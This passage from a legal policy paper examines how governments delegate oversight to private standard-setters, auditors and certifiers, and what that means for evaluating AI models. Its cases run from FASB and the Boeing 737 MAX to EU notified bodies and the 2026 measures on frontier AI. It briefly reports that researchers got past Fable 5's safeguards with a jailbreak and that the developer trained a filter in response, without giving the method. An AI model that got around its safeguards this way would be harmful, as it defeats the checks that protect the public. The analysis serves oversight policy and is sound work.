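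FASB can issue a new standard without a vote by the SEC, so it has more freedom than FINRA, whose rules usually need the SEC's approval. But FASB publishes its drafts for comment and usually gives companies a year or more to prepare, which leaves the SEC time to object.

FASB told oil companies to write off the cost of a dry well immediately. Small exploration companies, many of which had spread such costs over several years, protested that their profits would look erratic and investors would leave. In 1978 the SEC refused to require FASB's method, and FASB suspended most of its standard the next year. The SEC has rarely rejected a FASB standard in this way, but FASB knows it can.

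This arrangement still failed badly at Enron. The company kept debts off its books by placing them in separate entities, which accounting guidance allowed if outsiders supplied as little as 3% of the capital. FASB had been working on the subject since the 1980s without closing the gap, and it tightened the rules on such entities in 2003. FASB also depended partly on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms, those most affected by its decisions. Congress changed this in 2002 by requiring public companies to pay a fee to support FASB, whose budget the SEC reviews every year.

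FASB was still open to political pressure despite its compulsory fee. At a hearing in March 2009, members of Congress demanded that it relax the rules on how banks valued assets that nobody was buying, and FASB did so within three weeks. Public control over a private standard-setter can therefore help the industry as well as restrain it.

No court has struck down the SEC's reliance on FASB. The phone-bill decision might encourage a challenger, because the Supreme Court emphasized that no figure took effect without the FCC's approval. The SEC could answer that it gave its approval in advance when it recognized FASB and that it can withdraw that approval at any time. That argument is plausible, but an agency would be safer adopting each important AI standard separately.

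### Laws that adopt the latest edition

A law or regulation can make a private standard binding by naming it, which is called incorporation by reference. For example, a safety agency might require boilers to meet a specific edition of an engineering society's code. Congress has told federal agencies to use such standards where practical, which saves them from writing thousands of technical requirements. Difficulty arises when the private body publishes a new edition.

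Federal regulations deal with this by tying the rule to one edition of the standard. Under the rules of the Office of the Federal Register, an agency can incorporate only the edition that the Office has approved. If the engineering society changes its code, the old version stays in force until the agency amends its regulation. Agencies are slow to do this, and some federal workplace safety rules still refer to standards from the 1960s.

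Legislatures sometimes avoid the delay by adopting whatever edition is current. Pennsylvania did this in 1996, when it told doctors to measure injured workers' disabilities using the "most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association, a private body. The fourth edition was current then, but Mary Ann Protz, who had injured her knee at work, was later assessed under the sixth. A doctor gave her an impairment rating of 10%, below the 50% that would have kept her on total disability benefits.

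In 2017 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the provision because the legislature had let the association change workers' benefits by publishing a new edition, without setting any policy or any safeguard against arbitrary changes. The next year the legislature adopted the sixth edition by name and lowered the threshold to 35%. Elected politicians had now chosen the book, although most workers' ratings would come from the same one as before.

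By contrast, the Kansas Supreme Court in 2021 upheld a law that also referred to the sixth edition, partly by reading the guide as a starting point for a doctor's opinion rather than the final answer. Under that reading, a doctor can depart from the guide, so a revision does not automatically decide a case.

Either method would be harder to use for AI tests. A frozen edition of a test could be out of date within months, especially if the questions leaked into training data and models learned the answers. But a law that required audits under "the latest version" of AEF-1 would repeat Pennsylvania's mistake. An agency could update its rules faster by adopting routine changes through a fast procedure and keeping full notice and comment for changes that make a test harder or easier to pass.

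People also need to be able to read a standard that binds them, but many standards bodies earn money by selling copies. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit allowed a nonprofit to post standards online once the government had incorporated them into law. Publishing a secret test of an AI model's dangerous knowledge, however, would ruin the test and might help someone misuse the answers. A law could make the method and pass mark public while keeping the questions confidential, provided an agency could inspect them.

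### Boeing employees acting for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it. The FAA has delegated some of this work for more than 50 years. Under a program it established in 2005, a manufacturer can run a unit of its own employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA was meant to delegate familiar, low-risk matters and stay closely involved in anything new or critical to safety.

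The FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. These numbers come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

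One of the new features was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor at a time. On both flights that crashed, a faulty reading set it off repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

Boeing's unit had opportunities to warn the FAA. In 2013, an employee who represented the agency agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would attract less scrutiny. In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside the company about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data. The FAA did not hear about these concerns, and no rule required the employee to pass them on. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance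 assumed a response within four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had no duty to share this result either.

The committee's report is harsh about both Boeing and the FAA, but the more restrained official inquiry supports its main criticism. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But it also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence.

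The constitutional test for delegation would not have caught this problem, because the FAA kept the final decision. The agency lacked the information to decide well. In other safety disputes, some of its managers had also overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor.

Independent experts might have missed the danger too if Boeing had described MCAS to them in the same way. This is a reason to give AI evaluators a legal right to relevant information and to require developers to disclose bad results even if nobody asks about them.

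### What Congress changed in 2020

Before the 737 MAX crashes, Congress had been moving toward more delegation. A law of October 5, 2018, required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a manufacturer's approved procedures manual, subject to exceptions. The first crash came 24 days later, but the law could not have affected the aircraft's certification, which was already complete. Congress repealed the requirement in 2020, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

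The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over the people doing the delegated work. The FAA now approves or rejects each member of a manufacturer's unit. Under the U.S. Code, a company can appoint someone provisionally for at most 30 days, and only if the FAA is satisfied with its safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the Act also made it unlawful to put undue pressure on these employees or give them conflicting duties. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* reports that supervisors who do so face civil penalties and that the FAA must appoint safety advisors to communicate with the unit.

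Congress also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and required the FAA to check their assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain decisions on critical systems. It authorized $27 million a year for three years for the agency to recruit and retain technical staff.

The Act set up a panel of 24 members, including airline staff, union representatives, government experts and people from other manufacturers, to examine how companies handled their delegated work. The panel could enter their premises, inspect unredacted records and interview employees. The FAA could limit, suspend or end a company's delegation after considering the panel's findings, and had to explain publicly why it rejected any recommendation. The panel is a useful model for an advisory AI evaluator because it had strong powers to investigate but could not punish companies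 itself.

An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the unit that does certification work for the FAA, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. The FAA had taken back the final inspection of individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of this work, with the company and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors could then compare their results with Boeing's. An agency could make the same kind of comparison with an AI evaluator by rerunning a sample of its tests.

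A manufacturer can continue to pressure its regulator even after a disaster. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether the grounded aircraft could fly again.

### Private certificates in Europe

European product law relies on private certifiers more openly. The European Union sets broad safety requirements for products such as medical devices and lifts. For many of the riskier products, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national government has assessed and designated. With the certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. The manufacturer generally chooses and pays the notified body.

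The system's best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker that secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants before French authorities found the fraud in 2010. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but announced every visit, so PIP's staff could hide the evidence. It never examined the implants or the business records that might have shown PIP was buying too little medical gel.

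A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to be alert and take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements. The patients had relied on TÜV Rheinland's certificate, although they had neither bought it nor chosen the company, and national law determined whether they could claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany, while French appeals courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

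The EU has since tightened the rules. Notified bodies must visit device makers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. Officials from the Commission and other countries help to assess the notified bodies themselves. But fewer bodies qualified at first, and in 2023 the EU postponed deadlines for many older devices until 2027 or 2028, partly because of the resulting queues. Stricter supervision of certifiers can cause a shortage of them, which may put pressure on governments to delay the safeguards.

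European law also limits how much discretion an institution can delegate. In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community used two private bodies in Brussels to run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill. The Court of Justice ruled in 1958 that a public authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not the discretion to make policy. In 2014 the court applied the *Meroni* doctrine fairly generously and upheld an EU agency's emergency power to restrict short selling, because the law set detailed conditions and limits on its use.

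Deciding whether a scale is accurate fits comfortably within these limits, but deciding whether an AI system's risks are "acceptable" fits less well, because a certifier may have to choose how much risk the public should bear. It is debatable whether *Meroni* applies directly to notified bodies, since they normally work under contract with manufacturers after a national government has designated them, but the concern behind the doctrine still applies.

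### Certification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the same system for some "high-risk" AI, but less widely than many people assume. Developers can assess their own systems for most of the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need assessment by a notified body. AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device or another regulated product goes through that product's existing assessment procedure.

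The other private element is the harmonized standard, which European standards organizations write at the Commission's request. If the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's official journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Compliance is voluntary, since a company can try to prove safety in another way. But a developer of a biometric system may do its own assessment only if it fully applies the relevant standards. Otherwise, it has to go to a notified body.

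In a 2016 case about defective stone under an Irish building, the Court of Justice ruled that a harmonized standard is part of EU law even though a private organization writes it. The Commission starts the process, checks the result and decides whether to publish a reference to the standard. Officials can therefore stop a bad standard before it has legal effect, if they have the expertise to recognize it.

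*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lists late AI standards and delays in setting up national authorities among its reasons for postponing the high-risk requirements. The private organizations' slow progress on the standards thus helped delay the law, although they did not vote to delay it. The rules for the listed uses, originally due to apply from August 2026, now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, also postponed, apply from August 2, 2028. Bodies that already certify regulated products can assess the AI in them for now but must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

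The amendment also created an arrangement that *Meroni* covers more clearly. The Commission's AI Office now supervises many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts "on behalf of the Commission". The developer pays the body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs badly.

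This makes a public authority responsible for replacing a poor certifier and lets it do so quickly, though it will still need to know that the work is poor. The arrangement leaves out AI in regulated products, so in practice it should mainly cover biometric systems. General-purpose models themselves do not need a notified body's certificate. The Commission supervises them directly, and the voluntary code of practice does not give developers who follow it a presumption of conformity. Europe has therefore not given private certifiers control over the release of frontier models.

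### Exclusivity, automatic effect and a second look

Three features gave these opinions their force. People could not avoid the private body, its judgment had legal effect without a further official act, and no public authority reviewed the substance before somebody was bound or harmed. Not every case had all three:

| Private judgment | Could the company avoid it? | Did it take effect automatically? | Who could take a second look? |
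|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings before 2010 | Only by choosing another accepted agency | Yes | Nobody with power over the rating's substance |
| Accounting standards | No | Yes | The SEC, before or after the standard applies |
| The "most recent edition" of a medical guide | No | Yes | The legislature, by passing another law |
| Boeing's checks on the 737 MAX | Boeing's own unit did them | No, the FAA issued the certificate | The FAA, with incomplete information |
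| European notified bodies | Only by choosing another designated body | Yes | National authorities, often after sales begin |

If the law recognizes only a short list of private bodies, recognition is still exclusive even when developers can choose among them. Choice can even make matters worse, because the bodies compete for customers who want an easy pass. Licensing more AI evaluators would help with cost and delays, but developers should not be free to shop for a favorable result.

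The automatic legal effect of an evaluator's finding is the easiest feature to remove, because a statute can send the finding to an agency for a decision. Lawmakers may overlook this effect when it benefits the developer. If a certificate protected a developer from lawsuits, a mistaken pass would take away an injured person's claim, even though that person had no part in choosing the evaluator.

The second look is harder to ensure, because officials can have the final decision and still miss the danger, as the FAA did. Officials reviewing AI tests would need to check some passes as well as the failures, since developers will appeal a wrongful failure but have no reason to contest a wrongful pass.

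It is easier to leave a private opinion out of a law than to remove it later. The SEC was still removing references to credit ratings from its rules 13 years after Congress ordered it to.

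## Government pressure and market power without a statute

No federal law required AI developers to hire outside evaluators in 2026, but by December six leading companies had promised the White House that they would. A company may find it hard to refuse a government request for outside evaluation because officials threaten it or because the government will not buy from it if it refuses. Its competitors may also agree on a standard and shut out companies that do not meet it.

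### How Fable 5 left the market

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told agencies to design a voluntary testing program. The program would let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorized mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

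Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced two models off the market by other means. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and Anthropic refused.

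Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The company now needed an export license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

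Export rules let the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that it needs a license, without public notice or comment. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law against Anthropic unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the rules cover online access to a model. Someone who uses a model online receives its answers but not its weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. But the same rules let companies share a program's machine-readable code with foreigners in the United States, even though an expert can, with a lot of work,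 reconstruct the source code from it.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, a week after a customer sued. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also committed to giving government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, assigning staff to help them and providing computing power. The June 2 order had presented early access as voluntary, and Anthropic promised it when announcing that Fable 5 could return.

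The two sides still disagreed about the original finding. Sacks had described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including older and cheaper ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The company had nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimizing the problem, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check its view.

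Amazon's role was advisory, since a public official decided what to do about its report. That gave Anthropic little protection, because it had no hearing and no published standard to argue from before the order took effect. Amazon also develops its own AI models, so the evidence came from a competitor.

### The request to OpenAI

When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to offer the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

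OpenAI agreed to a staggered rollout in which it sent officials the names of customers and received feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The company called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the long-term default. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, then examined the model, and OpenAI released it broadly on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source said the administration had given the company a green light, and that a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

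The official was right about the law, but OpenAI made its choice two weeks after Commerce had shut down Anthropic's best models. OpenAI's chief executive had also just discussed GPT-5.6 with the commerce secretary, who wanted to be sure that the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. However, Axios' source said OpenAI began working with officials on the release before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear may not explain all of its cooperation. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning its existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". A company in such a regime cannot appeal, because the government has issued no formal refusal.

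### When persuasion becomes a threat

Officials may criticize a company or urge it to change, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unfit for young people. It had no power to punish anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the listed publications. One distributor stopped selling them. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" from officials.

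The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which supervised insurers. The National Rifle Association alleged that she had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that, if the allegation was true, Vullo had unlawfully coerced Lloyd's to punish the NRA's advocacy. No single factor decides whether an official's conduct is coercive. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

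OpenAI's strongest evidence of coercion would be Commerce's power, which the department had just used against Anthropic. OpenAI had also said publicly that it did not prefer a staggered release. But the reports describe a request and no threat to punish OpenAI for refusing. OpenAI would also have to show that releasing a model is protected speech, which courts have not settled. If releasing a model is not protected, the company would need another argument, such as that Commerce lacked authority under export law.

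An evaluator's published findings are much more clearly speech. Suppose an official dislikes an evaluator's reports and tells developers that their export licenses will go more smoothly if they hire someone else. The evaluator would be in the NRA's position and the developers in the insurers'. The evaluator could ask a court to stop the official, but it would need evidence that it lost the work because of the official's pressure rather than the developers' own preferences. Damages would be harder to get. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Vullo was personally immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. The developers would know most about the threat, but they would have good reasons not to testify against an agency that licenses them.

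### The government as a customer

The government has more freedom when it decides what to buy. The Pentagon is phasing in a rule that requires many contractors to obtain a cybersecurity certificate, often from an accredited private assessor, before they can win work involving sensitive information. A company can refuse the assessment and sell to other customers, but a firm that depends on defense contracts has little choice. Agencies could require AI audits in the same way.

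Such conditions are legally safest when they concern the product the government is buying. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled what they said outside the funded program. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit rejected an executive order that denied large federal contracts to companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The court found that the president was using purchasing power to regulate labor relations in conflict with federal law. An agency could therefore require an audit of the model it will use much more easily than an audit of every model the supplier sells. The supplier would have fewer arguments against the wider audit if Congress required it.

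Losing government business can also hurt a company's reputation with private customers. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Rozenshtein considers legally dubious. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June export controls by recalling that the Pentagon had already thrown Anthropic out. Each measure had its own legal basis, but a developer deciding whether to accept a "voluntary" audit would reasonably consider them together.

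### What the companies signed in September

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about a page long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes its four layers of control and auditing:

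1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

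The third layer gives the auditor a narrow role. The auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended", in wording reproduced by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), but the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs a filter to stop 90% of dangerous requests and it does, an auditor could truthfully approve it even if the other 10% were enough to cause a disaster. The company also chooses the auditor, and the published wording does not require the auditor to report its findings to the public or the government. The accord does not give evaluators a wider role, though they could negotiate one, as METR has done in its reviews of developers' risk reports.

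Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but promised to carry them out regardless (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

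The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The deadlines do not specify what an auditor should test or what counts as a failure.

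| Document or request in 2026 | What it involves | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | Developers may offer the government early access | Nothing |
| Commerce's letter to Anthropic, June 12 | A license before any foreign national uses the models | Civil or criminal penalties under export law |
| Request to OpenAI, June | A limited release to approved customers | No stated penalty |
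| Anthropic's commitments, June 30 | Early access, information sharing and joint research | No stated penalty, though Commerce could try to restore the controls |
| Accord, September 29 | Four layers of control and auditing | No stated penalty |
| Deadlines, December 3 | Dates for carrying out the accord | No stated penalty |

A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), a law firm's article on an earlier set of White House pledges, argued that the FTC could enforce them. The argument is strongest when a company makes a specific false statement, such as telling customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, and weaker when it misses a deadline and openly admits it. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for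 a first deception of this kind.

Officials also have informal leverage. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and that its vice chairs include Emil Michael and Andrew Ferguson. In 2025 Michael became the Pentagon's technology chief and Ferguson became chairman of the FTC. A company that skipped its audit would have to explain itself to people with experience of both contracts and enforcement. That might persuade it to hire an auditor, but probably not to choose a demanding one.

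### Whether the auditor acts for the government

If courts attribute an auditor's decision to the government, the decision is state action, and the auditor must respect constitutional rights such as due process. Otherwise, a developer that considers an audit unfair generally has to rely on its contract or ordinary business law. A claim under *Vullo* concerns the official who applied the pressure, not the auditor.

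In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), doctors and administrators at private nursing homes in New York had decided that some patients needed less care and should move to cheaper facilities. The state then cut or stopped Medicaid payments for their existing care. The Supreme Court held that the transfers were private decisions because the doctors had used their own professional judgment, even though the state regulated the homes heavily and paid most of the patients' bills. A government is responsible for a private decision if it coerces that decision, or encourages it so strongly that the choice is really the government's.

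In *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001), the Supreme Court looked at the private body as a whole. The association ran high school sports and had punished a private school for breaking its recruiting rules. Public schools made up 84% of its members, state education officials sat on its governing bodies without a vote, and its staff could join the state pension system. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the association was too entwined with the state to count as private. This finding of state action allowed the school to argue that the association had violated its constitutional rights, but the school lost that argument in 2007.

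Courts have mostly classed FINRA as private under these tests, since the government neither appoints its board nor funds it. In 2002 the Second Circuit held that brokers could not use the Fifth Amendment to resist questioning by FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, even though federal prosecutors were also investigating them, because the NASD was pursuing its own inquiry. The outcome can be different if a private regulator works for the prosecutors. In 2006 the SEC set aside the NASD's lifetime bar on Frank Quattrone, a banker who had refused to testify while facing criminal charges, because the NASD had not properly examined the evidence that it was acting jointly with the government.

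An auditor hired under the accord would probably count as private too. The White House pressed companies to hire auditors by a deadline, but it did not choose the auditors, write their tests or tell them what to conclude. Under *Blum*, a court would look at the decision that harmed the developer. If an auditor reports that a filter does not work and the board postpones a release, officials have encouraged the audit but not that result.

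The best argument on the other side comes from *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules allowed, but did not require, private railroads to test certain workers for drugs and alcohol. The Supreme Court still applied the Fourth Amendment, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing, plainly wanted it done and wanted to share the results. The administration plainly wants AI audits, but it has not overridden anyone's legal right to refuse one or claimed a right to the results. The situation would be much closer to *Skinner* if the administration began collecting auditors' raw evidence for investigations.

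A federal list of acceptable auditors might not by itself make their decisions the government's, since governments license many private professions. If an official told an auditor to fail a particular model, that decision would probably be the government's under *Blum*. If officials sat on the auditor's governing committee and helped run its work, the developer could rely on *Brentwood*. For now, federal involvement is light enough to keep the accord voluntary, so developers have no constitutional protection from an unfair auditor.

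### Rivals who write the standard

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and some companies plan a permanent standards body. If the largest developers agree on a test, cloud providers, insurers and customers may refuse to deal with anyone who fails it, and a smaller company could lose its market without any government involvement. The main legal limit on this power is antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition.

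*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a fire-safety association's vote on whether to allow plastic pipes for building wiring in its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. Steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic pipes failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against the largest steel-pipe maker. Antitrust law lets companies jointly ask a legislature for a restrictive law, but the Court held that this protection did not cover recruiting people to swing a private association's vote, even if lawmakers usually followed the association's decisions. The Court accepted that safety standards can benefit buyers if they are based on expert judgment and the procedures keep competitors' interests from controlling the outcome.

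An evaluator can also be liable for what its experts do. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading competitor helped arrange an inquiry to the engineering society about such devices, and a volunteer committee chairman wrote a reply suggesting that Hydrolevel's design was unsafe. The competitor's salespeople showed the letter to customers. The society was liable for its volunteers' actions even though it had not approved their plan or profited from it. An AI standards body that borrowed experts from developers would run the same risk whenever one of those experts interpreted a test that a rival developer's model had failed.

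Official status does not necessarily protect such a body from antitrust law. Dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters telling teeth-whitening businesses and others to stop. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by active competitors is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A state official must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them, and unused authority to do so is not enough. This test is stricter than the constitutional one in the phone-bill case, so an AI board with an inattentive state supervisor could satisfy the Constitution and still face an antitrust suit.

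Informal federal approval gives even less protection. In the 1930s, large oil companies bought surplus gasoline to hold up prices and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1940, saying that only Congress could authorize an exemption, even if officials had "winked at" the program. Trump's signature on the accord therefore does not make every agreement reached under it lawful.

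A shared method for describing risks carries relatively little antitrust risk. After the Fable episode, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If each company then decides alone how to respond, the scores could help all of them fix problems. Courts would weigh that benefit against any harm to competition.

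Suppose the companies agree that nobody will release a model with a high score until all of them are satisfied. Each could then delay a competitor by withholding its approval. If three rivals hold back a better model for six weeks, customers keep paying for the old ones, and the rivals gain time to catch up. Good intentions would not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding by engineers, who had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that arguments that competition itself is dangerous should be made to Congress.

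An agreement by chip makers or cloud providers not to supply an unaudited developer would raise a similar problem. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone connections with two Texas brokerages and refused to explain why. The SEC had no power to review that decision, and the Supreme Court held the exchange liable under antitrust law. The Court suggested that fair notice and a hearing might have changed the result, because the exchange had a statutory duty to regulate its members. AI companies acting under the accord have no such duty. Their legal risk would be lower if each supplier set its own policy, or if an independent evaluator published its findings and left everyone to respond separately.

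### Shelter under the Defense Production Act

Developers may have a sincere reason to want a joint pause, since a company that waits alone for better safeguards could lose customers to one that does not. One proposal would protect such an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets companies cooperate for national defense without the usual antitrust risk.

The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Federal officials then sponsor the agreement and chair the meetings at which companies develop it. The attorney general, after consulting the chairman of the FTC, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government publishes the agreement, which lasts up to five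 years, and both antitrust agencies monitor it. A company that is later sued can use the agreement as a defense, but only for actions it covers, and the company must prove that it followed the rules.

The government used this process in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic, with the aim of getting scarce goods to the people who needed them. An AI pause would instead keep a product from people who wanted it, and the attorney general would have to explain why separate pauses or a government order could not work. The case would be easier to make for a narrow agreement, such as sharing details of a dangerous jailbreak and delaying the affected feature for two weeks, than for an indefinite halt to all new models.

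Section 708 would protect companies that joined but would not bind a developer that stayed out. Officials might be tempted to threaten that developer with export controls or lost contracts, which would make it hard to call the agreement voluntary. If officials also chaired the meetings, approved the terms and supervised the pause, a developer could argue under *Brentwood* that the decision to hold back its model was partly the government's and therefore state action.

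## Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act and in state laws

Under the White House accord, developers choose their own auditors, and no statute penalizes a company that skips the audit. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make part of the accord legally binding by requiring the largest AI developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO could inspect the company, report on it and recommend fixes, but only the Secretary of Commerce could take a model off the market.

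The bill had not become law by December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It developed from a much broader draft that they had released for comment in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Several changes from that draft affect how much power an IVO would have.

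### Three tiers of developers

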